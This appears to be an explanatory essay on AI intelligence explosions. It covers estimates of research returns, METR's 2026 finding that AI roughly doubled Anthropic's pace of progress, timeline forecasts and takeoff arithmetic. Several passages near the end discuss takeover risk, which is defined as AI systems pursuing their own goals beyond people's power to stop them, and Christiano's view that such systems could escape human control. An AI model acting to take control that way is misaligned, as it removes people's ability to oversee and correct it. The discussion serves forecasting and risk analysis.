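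A rough calculation that Astral Codex Ten quotes from Davidson shows why most of the speedup in the model comes from software. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI reaches human level. He also assumes that training this AI takes 10³² operations over four months, which requires computers that perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. If each copy of the AI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of those computers can run 100 million copies, which would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. Davidson estimated that the first doubling would take about a month.

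That calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can work side by side without waiting for experiments. The full model includes a penalty for working in parallel, and it sets σ at about 0.67, which means slow tasks hold back fast ones. Even so, Astral Codex Ten found it hard to prevent an explosion by changing one setting at a time. Preventing one this way required values for parallel work or substitution that seemed out of line with the rest of the economy. A preset that made all the assumptions more conservative also prevented an explosion.

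In Davidson's median simulation, AI could do every job by about 2043, and he expected it to far surpass humans one to 12 months later. Even a detailed simulation like this can depend on a few guesses about people, such as Davidson's guess that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034. When Astral Codex Ten reviewed the model, it already considered that date far too late.

### Forethought's estimates

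In later work for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson focus on the software loop. They assume an AI that can do every task in AI research, then ask whether r is above 1. They collect estimates of r from several fields. Epoch AI produced most of these estimates by comparing efficiency gains with the number of researchers.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
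| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, but its estimate is imprecise, ranging from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general is the crudest. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

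Eth and Davidson's best guess of r for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. They raised their estimates because improvements made after a model's main training add to those made during it, and because efficiency figures don't count new abilities. Each adjustment could double r. They also acknowledge that computing power grew throughout the period these estimates cover. If some of the progress came from running more and larger experiments, the estimates overstate researchers' contribution, and r would be lower with hardware fixed.

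Eth and Davidson illustrate the effect of r with an AI that has just automated all AI research and doubles software in its first month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they put in the same range as current yearly progress from software and hardware together. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

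Any explosion must eventually end, because r falls to zero as software approaches the best possible use of the hardware. To judge how far away that limit is, Eth and Davidson compare AI with the human brain. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶, and the first AI able to automate AI research will probably use far more. On these figures, matching the efficiency of human learning would make AI at least 100 times more efficient. The brain is not an obvious limit either, since humans may just have been the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

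Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how much further efficiency could rise by interviewing people about possible improvements beyond the level of the brain and asking others to review the results. In a discussion of the paper, one author called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the simulations should have used a much wider range, with more weight on very large explosions. The limit is therefore even less certain than r. AI could advance much further with a modest r and a distant limit than in the brief burst of progress that a high r and a nearby limit would produce.

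### Why capability and efficiency both matter

Using a single measure of software assumes that enough worse researchers can replace a better one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

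Tadepalli shows that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, and their speed comes to limit the whole. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. This gives two returns, both of which must be above 1:

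efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability return = rate at which human-only work shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

Here σ describes how well research tasks substitute for one another. The more easily they substitute, the less it matters that people are slow at the remaining tasks, so human-only work doesn't have to shrink as fast.

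For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates. The growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year.

| What the estimate measures | Growth rate per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | One half |
| Compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | One sixth |
| Compute needed to train image-recognition models | 0.92 | One sixth |
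| Gains in training efficiency that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | One sixth |

The weighted average is 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has been growing at a rate of 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an efficiency return of 1.07, so close to the threshold that a 6% fall in the growth of efficiency would prevent an explosion in the model. If research effort also includes experiment compute, which Tadepalli treats as the upper end of his range, effort grows at a rate of 1.15 and the return falls to 0.8.

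Capability was harder to calibrate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software, and only that share counts towards an explosion on fixed hardware. He then used the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond a given time horizon. By that estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human-only work. On these figures, human-only work shrinks at a rate of 1.16 a year, well above the 0.34 that an explosion requires, and the capability return is 3.45.

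The capability return is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. Tadepalli used 96 tasks, but he estimated how quickly very long tasks become rarer with length from only the 15 that take more than four hours. If he includes all tasks longer than one hour, the return falls to about 1.4. It falls by a similar amount if tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Together, the two changes would lower it to about 0.5.

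To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from a range for each input.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and much of that evidence is weak. His results are more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

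The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and limits on that compute could prevent an explosion that the model allows. It also assumes that some work always remains for humans, and it counts better-than-human judgement about what to research only as extra efficiency. Full automation or better judgement could each lead to an explosion that doesn't occur in the model.

### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

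In Tadepalli's model, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity within a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the form of the equation and on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in steps, because a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

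Suppose each generation of AI takes six months, and successive generations multiply its capability by two, four, eight and so on. Growth is faster than exponential, but capability stays finite because only two generations fit into a year. Capability could become infinite by a particular date only if AI went through infinitely many generations before then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Halving it each time would do this. But if generations take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total time grows without limit, and capability is still finite at every date.

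Ord thinks it highly unlikely that AI could shrink the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this contributes little to AI progress, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself didn't change. Improving a model's main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Eth and Davidson argue that AI could keep shortening its own training, which would help growth accelerate for a while, but Ord argues that training time would eventually reach a minimum.

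He therefore expects growth to start out exponential, at the speed of human research, and then accelerate as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth may become exponential again at a much higher rate, until it flattens out near some limit. Growth at that rate could still be overwhelmingly fast. If generations took a month at their shortest and each one doubled the level of software, software would improve about 4,000-fold a year.

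Tadepalli estimates whether growth would accelerate, while Ord mostly examines how far acceleration could go. But Ord's paper also gives two reasons for caution about the 49%. First, small differences near the threshold lead to completely different outcomes, and Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 is very near it. Second, an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would only mean perfect reliability at that kind of task, and AI could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Tadepalli's calculation could therefore show almost no human-only work remaining even if the parts of research least like METR's tasks, such as choosing a research direction, had not sped up.

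*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of today's feedback loop by treating it as a chain of links. It measures each link by the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%, then multiplies these figures to get the loop's strength. If 1% better algorithms raised capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability sped up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.8%, the loop's strength would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Acceleration sustains itself only if the loop's strength plus the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones is above 1.

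Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would reach this threshold if each one-unit rise on the ECI made AI research 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per unit since coding agents became available. That suggests AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but they also find ample evidence that the gain per unit has been rising. Tadepalli's result is compatible with this because his model describes where growth would eventually go if recent rates of improvement continued, not whether AI already does enough of the research to sustain an acceleration.

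## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In November 2026 METR published the first outside measurement of how much AI is speeding up research at a leading AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Until then, people outside the companies had relied on trials with programmers, staff surveys and counts of code, all of which can be badly wrong.

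### Trials, surveys and lines of code

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. METR began a larger trial that August, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the new data were unreliable.

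Staff surveys have problems too. Anthropic relied partly on one in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) thought the results provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. In March, the median Anthropic employee reported a fourfold gain in output. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that a fourfold labour uplift would mean Anthropic could do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. The essay calls an uplift that large very unlikely.

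Code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools took hold, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, tried to work out the true gain. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and code and other work are partial substitutes in the Cobb–Douglas form, then:

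labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, because researchers would adjust how they spend their time.

| How well code replaces other research work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Partly (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
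| Easily (σ = 3) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster. They then have far more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest increase in code written per hour is enough to produce that much.

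The figure of eight is the weak point, because AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may now ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as necessary, Kwa's rough central figure from METR's early trial, the uplift is only about two. Kwa's overall estimate was 2.5. Kwa also cited a formula in which research speed rises with the 0.55 power of labour uplift, so doubling that speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. In July 2026, Kwa thought Anthropic might reach that uplift in the next year or so.

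### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

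The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures below, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
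|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making almost two years' worth of progress at the old speed in one year. The old speed was already high, because METR's baseline falls almost entirely after Epoch AI's public index sped up, around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. If the two indexes behave alike, progress at Anthropic is now about three and a half times as fast as the industry's was in 2023.

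The figure of 1.4 lies just outside the 95% interval of the main estimate. That interval covers only statistical error within one method, and the choice of method matters at least as much. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure, either that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, so small differences near the top of the scale now have a large effect on the results.

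Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that progress has sped up once unreleased models are counted, although the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier trend to 1.9 times. A year at that rate puts Anthropic roughly one year ahead of the earlier trend, which is tiny by the standard AI Impacts uses for historical jumps. If the higher rate lasts, it matters more than the one-year lead.

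### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. It was confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because compute hadn't grown any faster than before. It thought that other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later.

If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. If the contributions multiply instead of adding, AI's share of the speedup is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7.

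AI is already speeding up AI research, but so far the speed-up comes from people working with it. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR completely have reason to treat the 80% as a judgement.

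METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

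Anthropic seems to think the finding is about right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting the threshold requires that capabilities are improving, or are expected to improve, twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

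### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra estimates that it takes perhaps a tenfold labour uplift. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

**Better methods must make up for steady hardware growth.** Write c for the growth rate of training compute and m for the growth rate from better methods, both logarithmic, so that effective compute grows at a rate of c + m. If that total doubles and c stays the same, better methods must now supply 2(c + m) − c, which is 2m + c. Compared with before, that is:

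speed-up in methods = (2m + c) ÷ m = 2 + c ÷ m

Methods must now improve three times as fast if they used to contribute as much as computing power, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute twice as much. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the overall acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

**Labour must make up for fixed experiment compute.** AI assistance doesn't give researchers more computers for their experiments. Cotra assumes the Cobb–Douglas form with equal weights on labour and experiments, so with experiment compute fixed, research effort grows with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. The next table shows how strongly this depends on the weight given to labour.

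| Weight on labour | Uplift needed to double the speed of methods | Uplift needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| One-half (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| One-third | 8 | 27 |

The last row matches the estimate that computing power takes about two-thirds of research spending, which Tadepalli cites.

**The uplift must keep growing.** Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. Suppose each year of progress at the old rate made further progress take 1.5 times as much research effort, and growth in staff and computers exactly met that increase. At twice the speed, the effort required rises 2.25-fold in a year, but staff and computers still supply only a 1.5-fold increase. AI must supply the remaining factor of 1.5, which under the square-root rule takes 2.25 times as much labour as at the start of the year. Progress at Anthropic had already been faster for several months, so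 Cotra raised the estimate from four to nine to about ten.

An uplift of ten means that researchers achieve what they would if they did everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times as fast. This differs from having ten times the staff, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra doubts that any number of hires could have sped up Anthropic's research tenfold.

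Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and most of the uncertainty comes from the starting figure. If computing power and methods contribute equally to progress, and labour and experiments have equal weights, the first two steps turn a doubling of progress into a ninefold uplift, but they turn the 1.4-fold acceleration found with all developers' models into only a 3.2-fold uplift. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives an uplift between 2.6 and 25.

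Kwa's figure of 3.5 differs from Cotra's mostly because they are answering different questions. Kwa asks what uplift would double the speed of research, while Cotra asks what uplift would double the growth of capabilities, only part of which comes from research. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before that allowance, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 5.3 to 7.4 for Cotra's first step, in which research goes 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

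Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the other estimate of ten. The similar answers from two such different methods are reassuring, but METR's own trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. If staff have overestimated by a factor of three, the true uplift is four, which would fit an acceleration of about 1.5.

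### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Based on METR's findings, the group estimates that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026.

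Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AIs and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before they updated their forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest in the group, with even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

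They used several methods, most of which simply extend a recent trend.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research taste, or judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
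| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because, unlike the trend extrapolations, it allows AI to speed up its own improvement. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the model to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs they had kept.

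These methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic. They would all give later dates if the company's benchmarks exaggerated its progress or if its staff exaggerated their gains. The full model also gave METR's result less than a 4% chance, so some part of it was probably wrong. Filtering its runs keeps those that agree with the latest data but doesn't fix whatever caused the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

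Even so, the case for earlier dates doesn't depend on the model, because the group's simple extrapolation of research taste still gives 2027 while assuming no further acceleration from AI. Anyone who keeps a much later forecast has to argue that the recent pace won't last, that METR measured the wrong thing, or that the last part of the work will be much harder to automate.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower change. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives about 20%, even though his median date for full automation is 2040, so a late median can coexist with a substantial chance of an explosion within about two years. The two agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't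 large and that either is high enough to need a plan.

### Sooner, or more explosive?

METR's findings could change two separate expectations: how soon AI will be able to do all AI research, and whether progress will keep accelerating once it can. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that they strongly support an earlier date and moderately support an explosion. Davidson divides the feedback into a loop with three stages:

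higher ECI → more research labour → more total research effort → higher ECI

Increases in ECI now appear to add much more labour than Davidson had thought. In a year when AECI scores rose by about two years' worth of normal progress, useful research labour seems to have grown several times over. Cunningham and colleagues had already found signs of this, estimating that each ECI point was adding more to research productivity than the last.

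Davidson only slightly changed the link from labour to total effort, where a lack of compute for experiments could hold research back. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless on its own. This doesn't rule out progress reaching a limit at several times today's speed.

The formulas for partial substitutes show why. If labour and experiments have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour can only double research effort. A limit that tight is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, because Cotra's first step needs effort to rise two- to threefold. With an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is about fivefold. Research could then go 2.5 times as fast today, with an almost twelvefold labour uplift, and nobody would notice the ceiling until they were close to it. Each further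 gain would take much more labour than the one before.

Davidson made a modest upward revision to the last link, from research effort back to the ECI. METR thinks some of the acceleration in late 2025 had causes other than AI, and Davidson takes this as a sign that progress was easier to make than expected. People who doubt that AI has added much labour must explain the faster progress another way. Unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot, they must conclude that a given amount of research effort produces more progress than they thought, which would also strengthen the loop.

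Davidson thinks the outcome "could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. If AI takes over all AI research, progress will become much faster, even if it doesn't keep accelerating into an explosion.

### Where the doubts remain

Tadepalli's simulations left out the computing power needed for experiments, and this remains the biggest gap in the argument for an explosion. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks. One year without an obvious limit is also weak evidence about a process that would have to continue through many doublings. Some methods may work only at very large scale, so researchers would have to wait for bigger computers before they could find or use them.

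It is also unclear to what extent faster progress on benchmarks helps with work that is harder to score. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. Naam's comparison of test results with real use at OpenAI and Google suggests that the two can diverge. An AI's benchmark scores could improve twice as fast while its usefulness at work grew at the old rate.

METR's argument that AI is a cause partly answers this. If the acceleration comes mostly from AI's help with research, the models must be useful for real work at Anthropic, which a benchmark can't show. But the argument depends on the 80% estimate, and most of the evidence for that estimate is undisclosed. It also applies to work where conditions are unusually good for AI, because much AI research consists of code and measurable results, and the staff know the tools better than almost anyone.

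A superhuman AI researcher would still have further to go before it was better than people at nearly everything. Other fields have less data and slower feedback, and some need physical trials that faster thinking can't shorten. Lifland and colleagues forecast the two milestones separately, but allow little time between them. Christiano's answer to this objection, which Patel (2026) summarises in *Paul Christiano*, is that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. It would only need to be the best at enough of the skills that matter in a conflict, not at every human job. General superiority therefore matters less for questions of control, but Christiano's argument doesn't imply that AI could soon do every job.

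### Has Christiano given up on gradual takeoff?

Paul Christiano was the leading defender of gradual takeoff for years, so his recent forecasts surprised many people. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9–11 November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, in a series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the first lecture by warning of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. A takeover here means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control events and people can no longer stop them.

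A week later, in the interview with Patel, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Neither of these forecasts about dates and speed implies a jump, in which one discovery carries a system far past its predecessors. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that in his lectures Christiano expected AI itself to accelerate progress. In the interview he described automation quickly raising the quality and quantity of labour in AI research. This is the feedback he had always expected, in which each system helps to build a somewhat better one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh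 Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the picture remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

In these statements, Christiano does not withdraw his old claim that weaker versions come before stronger ones, though one remark seems to point the other way. He told Patel that there is "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He had just said that many things would go wrong and that people would probably need to slow the process down, so he appears to mean that society would cope badly, which can happen even if capabilities grow smoothly.

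Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. At about 3% growth a year, output rises by only 13% in four years. So if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy doubled during 2028, the takeoff would be fast by his own test. In 2018 he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, the same odds he now gives superintelligence within a year. The two forecasts aren't equivalent, because the economy could respond slowly. If output took four years to double after superintelligence arrived and only later doubled in one year, the takeoff would still count as slow, although AI had passed people in almost everything years before.

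So Christiano can still expect a continuous path, but one so steep that continuity offers much less protection. Suppose progress starts at twice the old rate and its speed doubles every six months. The first year then brings a little over four years of progress at the old rate. If the speed doubles every three months instead, the first year brings almost 11 years of progress. Anyone who measured AI only at the start and end of that year would find it nearly ten years ahead of the old trend, which is almost enough to count as a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' study, even though progress never jumped. Someone who measured every week would see a smooth curve but have only a few months to act on it.

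## How modest growth adds up over decades

AI could have very large effects without an intelligence explosion. If it keeps improving by a modest percentage every year, it will eventually be far beyond today's level. We can calculate how long that would take for a given growth rate, but it is harder to predict whether the improvement will last and whether AI's effects will grow with it.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

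A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)ᵗ times its original size after t years. Small differences in g therefore produce large differences in size over a century.

| Growth per year | 1% | 2% | 2.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to double | 70 | 35 | 28 | 23 |
| Size after 100 years | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 11.8 times | 19.2 times |

An economy that grows by 2.5% a year instead of 2% is barely ahead after one year, but 63% larger after a hundred.

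Halving a growth rate doubles the time needed to reach any given level and reduces the total gain over a fixed period to its square root. Suppose a technology would improve 10,000-fold in 20 years, which is a little over 13 doublings. At half the rate, it completes half as many doublings in that time and improves only 100-fold. It needs another 20 years to reach 10,000-fold.

People can therefore agree on a growth rate and still disagree about whether it is slow enough to be reassuring. The slower rate removes 99% of the gain for someone planning for the next 20 years, but for someone worried about what happens at the 10,000-fold level, it delays that level by 20 years.

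### From two working days to a working year

METR's older tasks could measure time horizons of up to about 16 hours, or two working days. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or almost seven doublings.

| How the time horizon grows | After 2 years | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 131 days | About 760 hours | 2.5 years |
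| Doubles every 7 months | About 170 hours | 4 years |
| Doubles every 24 months | 32 hours | 14 years |
| Adds 8 hours a year | 32 hours | About 250 years |

The first two rows use growth rates METR has measured for models since 2023 and since 2019. The 24-month doubling is hypothetical and more than three times slower than either.

The last two rows are equal at two years, and at one year the linear trend is slightly ahead, at 24 hours against just under 23. But the exponential trend reaches a working year more than two centuries earlier. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* says that slow takeoffs typically show linear or exponential growth, so "slow" can describe both trends. A forecaster who expects "slow" progress should say which kind, because a slow exponential trend looks linear only at the start.

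The best models have already passed the 16-hour mark. Faisal estimates that they are at about a working week, or 40 hours. A working year is 5.6 doublings from there, so the first three waits shorten to about two, three and 11 years.

Steady doubling makes up for large errors in the starting point fairly quickly. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lower the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Making up that difference takes about 0.6 of a doubling, or less than three months at the faster measured rate. Naam estimated a 33-fold gap between horizons on benchmarks and horizons on real work at OpenAI, which would take five doublings, or about 22 months, to close. But that calculation assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks, and Naam's figures for OpenAI give reason to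 doubt this.

### What a 2,000-hour horizon wouldn't tell us

A 2,000-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do somebody's job for a year. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours in March 2026, and its *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". All METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. METR says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or could do a whole three-year project alone, because none of its tasks involve a continuing exchange with a person.

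Many jobs also have no very long tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, the work of a clerk who handles 2,000 one-hour cases a year requires a one-hour horizon, plus whatever it takes to know the office and its customers. An AI might therefore do a year's work in some jobs long before its horizon reaches a year. Experience so far suggests caution, though. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* discusses why models with a one-hour horizon hadn't automated more, given that most emails take less than an hour to write.

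Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. METR explains that an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software tasks, partly because models were bad at reading the screen. If that ratio still held, an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 20 to 50 hours on visual tasks.

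### The argument from persistence

The case for large effects from modest growth has three premises:

1. AI capabilities keep growing by some percentage each year.
2. The size of AI's effects depends on the level of capability it reaches, however long it takes to get there.
3. Nothing offsets those effects as they build up.

If all three premises are true, slow growth eventually has effects as large as those of fast growth. The argument is valid, but each premise could be false.

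**Growth may level off.** Growth along an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it gets fairly close to its ceiling. Suppose time horizons will level off at 400 hours, short of a working year. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 40 hours it would still be 90% of its original value. A doubling time that began at 131 days would have lengthened to about 146, which is within METR's margin of error of 107 to 161 days, so nobody could detect the slowdown. METR has seen no sign of one, but it also notes that tiny differences in early data can produce very different estimates of a ceiling.

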